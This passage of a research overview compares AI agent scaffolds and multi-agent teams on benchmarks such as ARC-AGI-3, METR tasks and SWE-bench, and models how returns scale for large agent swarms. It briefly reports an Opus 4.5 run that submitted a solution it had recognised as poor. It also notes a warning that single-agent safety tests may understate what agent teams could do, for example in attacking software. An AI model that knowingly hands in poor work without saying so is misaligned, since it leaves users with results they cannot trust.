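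OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. It also dropped the oldest actions once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens by a factor of six.

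Astra's two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Across reasoning settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard scaffold but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, even with reasoning set to "none". The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper. At the maximum setting, the run cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 in the standard scaffold.

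OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard scaffold takes away something Astra had learned to rely on. Much of the gap is therefore better explained by the standard scaffold limiting Astra than by the other scaffold being cleverly designed. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize measured it independently and now reports both. ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold to allow like-for-like comparisons between companies, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

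Comparing scores from different scaffolds can make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold. Changing the model therefore still added about 55 points, and changing the scaffold added about 37 more.

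### METR's time horizons in Claude Code and Codex

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It usually runs models in its own scaffolds, and critics have asked whether the models would do better in commercial products. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by Nikola Jurkovic, tested this with two models and found no statistically significant difference.

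ReAct, the simpler of METR's scaffolds, is a loop of actions and results. In Triframe, one subagent gives advice before every action, others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Jurkovic compared ReAct with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for GPT-5. He then resampled the data many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

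The commercial scaffolds might have needed more tokens, so Jurkovic raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million. The preliminary estimate barely changed. He also checked failed runs for technical faults and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might have done better than plain GPT-5, although Jurkovic doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. People usually check in on Claude Code and Codex during a task, which METR's tasks do not allow. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end, recognised only then that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

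METR's result rules out a very large advantage for the commercial scaffolds on these tasks, but not a moderate one. It also fits the ARC-AGI-3 results. ReAct already lets a model act and learn from what happens, so Claude Code didn't add that ability. The best scaffold may still depend on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

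### Will better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to be at least as important in the future as they are now. They think companies will spend more computation on improving scaffolds, including through automated design, and will build ones that combine several models for longer tasks. They also expect gains from developing a model and its scaffold together. For example, Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code, then adjust Claude Code to suit the new Claude, which outside developers can't easily copy. Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench when run in Claude Code, though the data can't show that joint training was the reason. METR found no such advantage for Opus 4.5.

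They admit the opposite is possible. There may be little room to improve on today's best designs, in which case progress would be quick while everyone adopted them and slow afterwards. Or future models might make whatever tools they need. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) connects this second possibility with AI researcher Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, on the long-term value of general methods that exploit growing computation. It also cites a comparison called Exgentic, in which the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the agent's design did, although the design still mattered for any given model.

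Astra can already write some of the tools that an engineer might once have built into a specialist scaffold. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a third scaffold, which let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. But the scaffold still had to provide a place to run the programs, because a model can't supply that for itself. Training can make hand-written procedures redundant more easily than it can replace access to a computer, stored files or other agents.

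*AI4AI at Test-Time* found that stronger models also leave scaffolds fewer mistakes to correct, and that scaffolds have to intervene more selectively to avoid spoiling correct answers. Its best scaffolds could still fix about 83% of the remaining errors, partly by using ordinary code to answer questions.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, and the results went against its preregistered prediction that the most capable models would gain least from scaffolding. That pattern would be expected if models were steadily learning to do the work of scaffolds themselves. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from scaffolds with separate planning steps or roles, and its accuracy varied by as much as 28 points depending on the scaffold. On the easier questions, more capable models did gain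 less in one version of the analysis. One possible explanation is that models outgrow the scaffolding they need for easy tasks while harder tasks create new uses for it. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one benchmark, and scaffolds with several roles also tend to use more computation.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* also gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit to last. It shows that a model able to carry out every step of a scaffold's procedure may still be unable to perform the whole procedure alone. But larger models and longer reasoning can narrow or close that gap, and developers keep producing both, so next year's model may not need a scaffold that this year's model depends on.

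The catch-up forecast fits the accuracy results better. The largest gains came when the baseline lacked something useful, such as Astra's earlier reasoning, or when the scaffold suited a particular test. When both scaffolds were adequate, accuracy often differed little between them, though cost could still differ a lot. New models may need new scaffolds, so the catch-up could happen more than once.

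Repeated catch-ups would produce a lasting acceleration in AI progress only if the scaffolds' advantage kept growing. Suppose prices fall tenfold a year and every new model comes with a scaffold that makes it 100 times cheaper to use. Users would always be two years ahead of where they would have been without the scaffolds, but prices would still fall only tenfold a year. If the scaffolds' advantage doubled from 100 to 200 over a year, prices would fall twentyfold in that year. Gundlach and colleagues have no data over time to show whether the advantage is growing. An experiment could test this by running scaffolds from several years with models from several years, to see whether newer scaffolds keep adding more to the same model and whether that benefit survives when the model improves.

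## Controlled experiments on teams of agents

Replacing a single agent with a team usually increases the resources used as well as changing the scaffold, as it did with Claude Research. Controlled experiments try to isolate the effect of teamwork by giving the team and the single agent the same resources, and their results vary widely. In the largest experiment, one team scored nearly twice as high as the single agent on a test of financial analysis, while another scored 70% lower than the single agent on a planning game.

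### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 30% of its attempts, and a program can check whether an attempt worked. If five copies try separately and their successes are independent, at least one succeeds 83% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁵ is about 0.83. A team of five agents that work together and succeed 80% of the time therefore does slightly worse than five separate attempts, even though it does much better than a single attempt by one agent.

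A fair test therefore gives the single-agent side the same total budget as the team. For a team of five, the experimenter can let one agent work five times as long, which shows whether the team does better than one agent with more time. Or five agents can work separately while the experimenter keeps the best result, which shows whether communication adds anything to the extra attempts. This second comparison only makes sense if a score or a test can identify the best result.

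The team and the single agent also need the same tools and similar effort put into their prompts. If only the team can search the web, or if its designers spent a month on its prompts and an afternoon on the single agent's, researchers can't learn much about teamwork from the result. How the budget is measured also matters. Researchers have matched the two sides by model calls, reasoning tokens, game actions or hours. A team can be equal on one measure and use far more on another, because its members use tokens to read each other's messages.

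Teams of agents often lose their advantage over a single agent when both have the same budget. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a chain of three specialised agents on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, using an automatic search to improve the instructions for both. With the same number of model calls, the chain succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.80). When the chain got two to three times the compute, both had a success rate of 73.9%.

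The Decoder's *when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a Stanford study that compared a single agent with five team designs, using four models and two tests of multi-step reasoning. At equal compute, the single agent was almost always the best option or as good as the best. The researchers attribute this to handoffs between agents, each of which can lose information, whereas a single agent keeps everything in one line of reasoning.

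*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that teams had a small advantage at equal compute over self-consistency, a majority vote over separate answers. Debate between agents beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, in which a model combines several answers into a new one, beat it by 2.7 points. These results don't contradict the Stanford study, which used a different baseline. A team could beat a vote over many short answers and still lose to one agent that reasons for longer.

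### 260 configurations on one budget

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested five arrangements:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs a final step joins together without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which a lead agent hands out work and checks what comes back
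- a decentralised team, whose members debate in rounds until they agree
- a hybrid, with a lead agent and some direct messages between the others

They ran these with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Every configuration used the same tools and prompts, and the budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

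| Test | Single agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19%) |
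| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70%) |

The changes in brackets are relative, so the 81% gain on Finance Agent is a rise of 28 percentage points. The average change across all teams and tests was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues read the agents' logs to see why finance and planning differed so much. To assess a merger, one agent can study the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, and the lead agent can combine their reports. A single agent covered these topics one after another, each in little depth. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another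 to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, because looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

The researchers also propose a general rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule comes from a regression in which the predicted benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises, reaching zero at about that level. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule held for 94% of model-test pairings. Workbench was an exception, where the decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent that scored 62.9%.

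The statistical support for the rule is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. When they allowed for having only six benchmarks, the term for the shrinking benefit became a "directional" pattern instead of a confirmed effect. They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score passed the stricter test. But that coefficient is positive, which means that systems of every kind do better on tasks that single agents already do well, not that the benefit shrinks on those tasks.

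Their second rule is that teams do badly on tasks with many tools, because coordination uses up tokens that the agents need for operating the tools. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. If the 4,800 tokens are spread evenly, the single agent has about 670 per turn and the hybrid team about 110.

However, the decentralised team beat the single agent on Workbench, which had the most tools (16), and the centralised team's 19% loss came on Terminal-Bench, which had only two. In the regression, the term for overhead on tool-heavy tasks was not significant (p = 0.21). A related term was significant, but its sign fits the theory poorly. Taken alone, it implies that more efficient systems do relatively worse as the number of tools grows, and single agents were the most efficient.

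Errors spread most in the independent teams. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for them and 4.4 for centralised teams, compared with 1 for a single agent. The figure estimates how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many more answers were wrong. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams also made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose members or leader checked the work made 22.7% fewer. The independent teams had an unusually weak design, though, because nothing in the system voted on the answers or picked the best one.

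The regression is good at ranking arrangements but poor at predicting scores. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 54% for a method that used only the model's capability. It explained 37% of the variation in the held-back configurations' success rates, but a version that used only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The held-back configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the regression predicted success on it poorly, so it offers little help with an unfamiliar kind of task.

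The token budgets may not have been equal either. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the paper reports three times as much success per 1,000 tokens for single agents. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens by that count, perhaps because it includes the messages they read. This makes the teams' losses stronger evidence against them, but some of their gain on Finance Agent may have come from using more tokens.

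### Why ten copies may count as four

Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the model misunderstands how the online shop's discount code works, all ten copies in a vote may give the same wrong answer. Effective team size measures this redundancy. It is the number of independent agents that would provide as much evidence as the actual team.

Suppose each of N agents makes an estimate with variance σ², and any two estimates have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, while the average of M independent estimates has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

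M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, ten agents count as about 3.6 independent agents, and a hundred count as about 4.8. The total stays below 5 however many agents are added, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows. Statisticians have long used the same correction for surveys whose respondents resemble each other.

The correlation may itself change with the size of the team. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, replace ρ with cN^(−β). Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. The constant c sets how strong the correlation is, and β sets how quickly it fades as the team grows. If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team.

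An experimenter can estimate c and β from a small pilot by running teams of two, three and five agents, measuring how varied their answers are, and fitting the curve to the results. A team that splits evenly between two answers has an effective size of two, and a unanimous team has an effective size of one. Bertalanič and Fortuna used such pilots to predict the effective size of teams of 7 to 30 agents. Their average error was at most 12% in each of three model families, compared with 31% or more for two other kinds of curve.

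In their main experiments, copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered a question separately and then revised their answers twice. On difficult arithmetic problems, when the copies saw each other's answers, c was 0.57 and β about 0, so even an unlimited number of agents would count as only 1.8. When each copy saw only its own earlier answer, β was about 0.25 and 30 agents counted as roughly six. On hard multiple-choice questions, the limit under debate was about 1.2. Debate explains little of this low limit, because the correlation was already 0.97 before the copies exchanged answers.

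When every member of a team gives the right answer, the team's effective size is one, but it doesn't need to be larger. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured whether the copies got the same questions right and wrong. On this measure, every condition hit a fixed limit, including the arithmetic problems without discussion. The copies gave different wrong answers but tended to fail on the same problems, which voting cannot fix.

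Two controls showed that the discussion itself contributed little. In one, each agent reread its own answer, and in the other it read other agents' answers to unrelated questions. Rereading raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and debate stayed within 3 points of rereading. The number of other agents whose answers each agent read and the number of rounds mattered only through their product. Reading four agents' answers for one round made the agents converge about as much as reading one agent's answers for four rounds. Of the changes tested, only mixing models from different families lowered c.

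These experiments mostly tested small models on exam-style questions, without tools. The only new information an agent could get from its teammates was the output of other copies of the same model. An agent that can run a program or try a move in a game may get information that none of the copies had.

### Too much talk and too little merging

Two other studies tested at what team size adding agents starts to hurt performance. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, put one to eight copies of a model in a group chat, where each copy read all the earlier messages before writing its own. Teams of small models did worse than a single agent. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy usually rose at first and then fell as the team grew.

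Li and colleagues blame coordination overhead, meaning repetition and conflicting lines of argument, but longer conversations could also have been the cause. To check, they padded every conversation to the same length with filler. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. But each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so four agents gave only four more correct answers than eight, and the rise and fall could easily be chance. The number of tokens also grew with the square of the number of agents, so where larger teams did worse, they did so despite using far more tokens.

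*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) found a different bottleneck in 1.5 million interactions among teams of 8 to 512 agents. The study recorded each time an agent delegated a subtask, revised a claim, contradicted a claim or merged several claims into one. As teams grew, agents delegated and contradicted more, but merging did not keep up, so they opened more lines of work than they brought together. A small group of agents also did a growing share of the reasoning.

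Venkatesh and Cui then added a rule to the scaffold that triggers a merge whenever a line of work has branched much more than it has merged. Success rates rose, and they rose most where the imbalance had been worst. This is good evidence that weak merging causes some of the failures, and it suggests that a better scaffold can prevent them. The study did not compare the teams with single agents on the same budget, so it does not show whether the improved teams were a better use of that budget.

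### Teams against single agents with ample time

The best evidence for teams comes from longer tasks. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues from UC Berkeley and Microsoft Research gave agents a shared folder and no leader or roles. Each agent had to choose a different approach and post its results as it worked. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it had to keep some variation of its own.

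The main test ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Every agent had the same allowance of moves, alone or in a team. Teams of five finished 8.0% of games, and the best of five separate agents finished 2.2%. On the game LP85, all 64 solo runs failed, while teams succeeded in 65% of their 20 runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the true solo success rate were 4.6%, about the highest plausible rate after 64 failures, at least one of five solo agents would succeed only 21% of the time.

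Park and colleagues also calculate that it would take 33 separate agents to match a team of five across all the games. This estimate depends heavily on a few successful runs. The teams finished only four of the 25 games, and on two of those the solo agents had succeeded exactly once in 64 runs. If the solo agents had succeeded twice on each of those two games, the estimate would have been about 21 agents.

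The compute matching holds up fairly well, except that the teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of separate agents with an equal allowance of moves. But by the paper's count, the 33 separate agents needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the team they matched. On LP85 and one other game, a single agent also received five times the usual number of moves, the same total as a team. It never finished the other game, and on LP85 it reached no level in more than 10% of runs. So the teams beat a single agent that had the same total number of moves, but only on two games, which Park and colleagues had picked because teams did well on them.

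When a team of five had to share one agent's budget, the single agent instead got further in both games. Across the full set of games, separate agents were also ahead of teams until each had produced about 400,000 output tokens. Coordination slows a team at the start, and a small budget runs out before the team can catch up.

A packing puzzle gave a cleaner comparison, because the teams and solo agents used the same number of agent-hours. The agents wrote programs to fit irregular tiles into as small a rectangle as possible. After three hours, the best of 20 teams of three filled 94.5% of the space on average, and the best of 60 solo agents filled 88.3%. Even with up to 72 hours, the best solo agents stayed below 90%. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each tile where it touched the most other tiles, but its program was too slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first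 agent's message alone and made it fast, and a third extended it to count contact with the sides of the rectangle.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with separate agents on twelve long tasks, from writing formal proofs to speeding up kernels. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours each, and the members of a team shared a forum. A team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the twelve tasks. On one of those eight, classifying the nodes of a network, an average agent scored 52.1, the best of ten scored 69.1 and an average team scored 79.0.

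An experimenter with 100 agents can run them separately or in ten teams of ten. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of ten attempts averages about μ + 1.54σ and the best of 100 about μ + 2.51σ. On the network task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of 100 agents should therefore score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or 82, and the best of ten teams about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or 92. The teams' higher average more than makes up for their smaller number of attempts.

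The measured results mostly agreed. Ten teams beat 100 separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks, by an average of 27% over all twelve. Without one proof task, where the teams nearly tripled the score, the average is 12%. Each figure rests on the best result from a single pool of runs, so luck played a part. A single team of all 100 agents did worse than ten small teams on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, because the members copied each other and converged on one solution.

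They also tested giving a single agent more time. On the network task, extending a solo run from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score by 0.7 points. Having two agents work together for 6 hours, which uses the same number of agent-hours, raised it by 5.4 points.

*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) tested agents on planning routes for robots that must not collide. A team of three agents found the best plans but took about seven minutes, compared with about four and a half for three agents working separately. When the task grew to two floors, a single agent struggled with its size, while each member of a six-agent team had to deal with only one floor.

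### Which tasks reward a team

Whether agents can check their progress best explains the differences between these results. On the exam questions that Bertalanič and Fortuna used, agents had no way to tell a good answer from a popular one, so they drifted towards the majority. In a game or a packing puzzle, a cleared level or a higher score shows that an agent has made progress. The limit on effective team size applies when a team combines its answers by voting or averaging. With a reliable check, one correct agent is enough, even if all the others share a mistake. Park and colleagues saw this contrast in their own results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the feedback may not rank unfinished solutions reliably, a team of two beat a single attempt but not two separate ones.

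Token budgets explain much of the remaining difference in results. The trials by Kim and colleagues averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 teams lagged until each member had produced about 80 times that number. The counts are not strictly comparable, but most of Kim and colleagues' teams may have stopped while they were still getting organised. The Finance Agent results show that a small budget can be enough if the parts of the task are separate from the outset.

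Teams of agents can help even when a task's steps must be done in order. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game come in a fixed order, like the steps of a PlanCraft recipe, but each level takes a lot of searching, and one agent's discovery can move the whole team on to the next. Crafting a wall in PlanCraft takes almost no searching, so extra agents have little to contribute.

The same distinction may explain why the studies disagree about leaders. Teams with a lead agent did best on Finance Agent, where the parts of each task could be listed in advance. On three of Wang and colleagues' tasks, teams with a manager did worse than separate agents, because the workers waited for instructions and heard of each other's findings only through the manager. A manager will find it hard to assign work sensibly when nobody yet knows which approach will succeed.

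Teams can also help only when a single agent's performance leaves room for improvement. When Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that were easy for that model but still helped on hard ones. Every solo run of Sonnet 4.6 failed at LP85, an ARC-AGI-3 game, but GPT-6 Astra now handles ARC-AGI-3 without a team. A team can therefore reach a result before any single agent of its generation, then lose that advantage when the next model is released.

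No experiment has yet isolated the effect of checkable progress. Researchers could do so by hiding the score from half the teams in the packing puzzle and keeping everything else the same. Understanding AI points out that AI research is a long task with checkable progress. That is true of making a kernel faster, where a score arrives within minutes, but less true of deciding which idea deserves a months-long training run.

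## Returns to adding agents, from ten to ten thousand

Most of the teams that beat a single agent in controlled experiments had ten members or fewer. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and some arguments for an intelligence explosion involve millions. How much such numbers could speed up AI research depends on what the hundredth or ten-thousandth agent adds. Developers have compared team sizes up to 100 agents. They have demonstrated larger swarms, but without running smaller teams for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the agents were needed.

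### How much faster N agents work

Suppose N agents work N^λ times as fast as one. The exponent λ measures how well a job divides among them. At λ = 1, twice as many agents finish in half the time, and at λ = 0 extra agents save no time. Economists call the loss when λ is below 1 "stepping on toes". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to duplicated work and coordination problems. Duplication is especially wasteful in research because anyone can reuse an idea, so a second copy of the same paper adds no value, as Epoch AI points out.

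If one agent needs time T(1) to reach a given result, a team of N needs

T(N) = T(1) / N^λ

and uses N × T(N) = T(1) × N^(1−λ) agent-hours. At λ = 0.6, 100 agents finish 100^0.6, or about 16, times sooner than one agent and use 100^0.4, or about 6, times as many agent-hours. A job that takes one agent 160 hours would take the team about 10 hours and use about 1,000 agent-hours.

To estimate λ, an experimenter picks a target score, lets teams of different sizes work until they reach it, and compares the times. For two team sizes,

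λ = ln(T₁/T₂) / ln(N₂/N₁)

In an invented example, one agent reaches the target in 40 hours, ten agents in 10 hours and a hundred in 3 hours. The step from one to ten gives λ = ln 4 / ln 10, or 0.60, and the step from ten to a hundred gives 0.52. With results from more team sizes, the experimenter can plot the logarithm of the time against the logarithm of N. If the points lie on a straight line, λ is the steepness of its downward slope. If the line flattens, λ is shrinking, and a forecast for 10,000 agents based on the first ten will be too optimistic.

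Failed runs make λ harder to estimate. If half the solo runs never reach the target and the experimenter drops them, a single agent looks faster than it is and the estimate of λ is too low. If every solo run fails, the experimenter has no T(1) and can only compare teams with larger teams.

The experimenter also has to decide whether N counts all the agents started or only those running at once. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct subagents, records the average number of subagents running at once. A swarm might start 100 agents but have only 20 running at a typical moment. If it finishes eight times as fast as one agent, λ is 0.45 with N = 100 and 0.69 with N = 20.

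*SwarmBench* also reports a "parallelism gain", which divides the time the work would have taken in sequence by the time it took. This is easy to confuse with the speed-up over a single agent. If ten subagents each work for an hour at the same time, the parallelism gain is 10, even if five of them only repeat what the other five do. But a single agent might have done the job in four hours, because it wouldn't have had to read the same files ten times or write reports for other agents. The speed-up over a single agent would then be 4.

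### What developers have measured

Noam Brown has said that four copies of GPT-5.6 finish some benchmarks in half the time of one copy. If speed grows as the number of agents to the power λ, this implies a λ of 0.5. In a post that Understanding AI quotes, Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, and says this range is very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. At those values, 100 agents would finish a task 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent but use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours.

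Brown's figure is at the bottom of Ord's range, but it compares one agent with four, so it is weak evidence about λ for a thousand agents. Understanding AI suggests that λ may rise as developers get better at training agents to work together, and that it may already be higher for AI research, where agents can often check their progress.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a setting called Ultra, which lets the model start subagents. According to the software company Arcade, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 without Ultra and 91.9% with it, so the failure rate fell by more than a quarter. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than from the subagents, because the two scores don't show how a single agent would have done with as much computation as Ultra used.

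Ultra can also make comparisons between companies less clear. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi credits Sol with a new high of 92% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88% for Anthropic's Mythos. The 92% appears to be the Ultra score. Without subagents, Sol's lead would have been about one percentage point.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 are more useful because they cover several lengths of time and teams of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. According to Understanding AI's account of the system card, Anthropic's document describing the model and its tests, the biggest improvement came between 1 and 10 agents, and further agents added much less. The teams of 10 and 30 trailed the team of 100 at two hours but later caught up.

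That pattern suggests that going from 10 agents to 100 mostly saved time. A gain in capability is more likely between 1 and 10, since Understanding AI describes teams catching up, but not the lone agent. Anthropic's older figures for Claude Research don't help settle this, because they compare only one team design with a single agent, and the team used 3.75 times as many tokens.

In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Agent Swarm with the model Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had trained the system's lead agent to start specialised subagents and run them in parallel. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a copy of the system with the same basic design but without the special training. The lead agent decides what team it needs, and each worker receives only its own part of the material and returns only its results.

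Doubleword, which sells access to AI models, used its copy to show that dividing a job can reduce the total computation. The swarm worked through files containing about 2.4 million tokens, using 5.6 million tokens at a cost of about $6.70. Doubleword estimated that a single agent running Claude Opus would have needed about 300 million tokens and cost about $300, even with a discount for repeated text. A single agent's scaffold resends the whole record of its work to the model at every step, and that record grows with each file. In the swarm, each file goes to one worker, whose record stays short.

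The comparison overstates the swarm's advantage. The two sides used different models at different prices, and Doubleword projected the single agent's total from a run that had covered about 7% of the files. A better scaffold could also have removed much of the difference by clearing the single agent's context after each file and keeping only notes. But the mechanism is real, so for jobs that are mostly reading, a swarm need not cost more than one agent, even if λ might suggest otherwise.

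### Two curves for the same swarm

The same swarm can look like a great success on one chart and a waste of money on another. As an invented example, suppose that λ is 0.6, so a team of N agents running for t hours has an effective working time of h = N^0.6 × t. Suppose also that the team's score depends only on h and climbs towards a ceiling of 90 according to the formula 90 × (1 − e^(−h/20)). The formula gives the following results.

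| Agents | Score after 2 hours | Score after 24 hours | Hours to reach a score of 80 | Score after 100 agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 63 | 44 | 89 |
| 10 | 30 | 89 | 11 | 78 |
| 30 | 48 | 90 | 5.7 | 65 |
| 100 | 72 | 90 | 2.8 | 49 |

The columns compare the same agents in different ways. After two hours, the largest team is far ahead, but after 24 hours it leads a team a tenth its size by only one point. Each tenfold increase in agents, including the last, cuts the time to reach a score of 80 by a factor of four. A chart of final scores would miss this speedup and suggest that the last 90 agents contributed nothing. The final column compares the teams at equal cost, and the single agent wins easily, as it must whenever λ is below 1.

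The Opus 5.5 results resemble the first two columns. They are compatible with a λ that stays fairly high up to 100 agents and with one that has started to fall. Distinguishing the two would require knowing when each team reached the same score.

The two charts can give different impressions even without a ceiling. Suppose every doubling of effective working time adds 5 points. At λ = 0.6, ten times as many agents work about four times as fast, which is two doublings, so each tenfold increase in agents adds about 10 points. On a chart of scores, the returns look very poor, because adding 9,000 agents to 1,000 brings the same gain as adding 9 agents to 1. On a chart of times, every tenfold increase still cuts the wait by about three quarters.

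This explains part of the disagreement about swarms. Ord's λ describes time, while Naam looks mainly at how much harder a problem a larger team can solve, and concludes that the returns are logarithmic or worse. Both could be right about the same swarm. For AI research, the time chart matters if one agent would eventually reach the result, and the score chart if the research needs something no single agent would ever find.

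In the table's model, every team has the same ceiling. If 100 agents levelled off at 95 and ten agents at 90, the larger team would be more capable as well as faster, and the smaller one would never catch up. There are signs of this in some experiments. On Wang and colleagues' network task, two agents working together for six hours improved more than one agent working for twelve, which cannot happen in the model with a λ of 1 or less. In the paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, there was also a game that only teams could finish. Wang and colleagues warn that safety tests of single agents may therefore understate what a team could do, for example in attacking software. These teams were small, though, and the results don't show that the ceiling keeps rising from 100 agents to 10,000.

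### How quickly the returns shrink

Naam distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns, which differ greatly in their effects on a large swarm. Under a power law, output grows as the number of agents raised to some exponent below 1. Doubling the output takes 4 times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times as many if it is 0.2 and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Under saturating returns, output approaches a limit, however many agents are added.

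A test with a small team cannot distinguish between these. In the table below, ten agents always work four times as fast as one, and the columns show three ways speed could scale beyond ten agents.

| Agents | Power law (λ ≈ 0.6) | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 16 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 256 | 13 | 6.0 |

At 10,000 agents, the power law gives more than 40 times the speed that the saturating curve does. Forecasts that use a constant λ assume the power law.

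Larger swarms can even be slower than small ones. mempko, in *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, applies a formula that the computer scientist Neil Gunther developed for machines with many processors. The speed of N workers, relative to one, is

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

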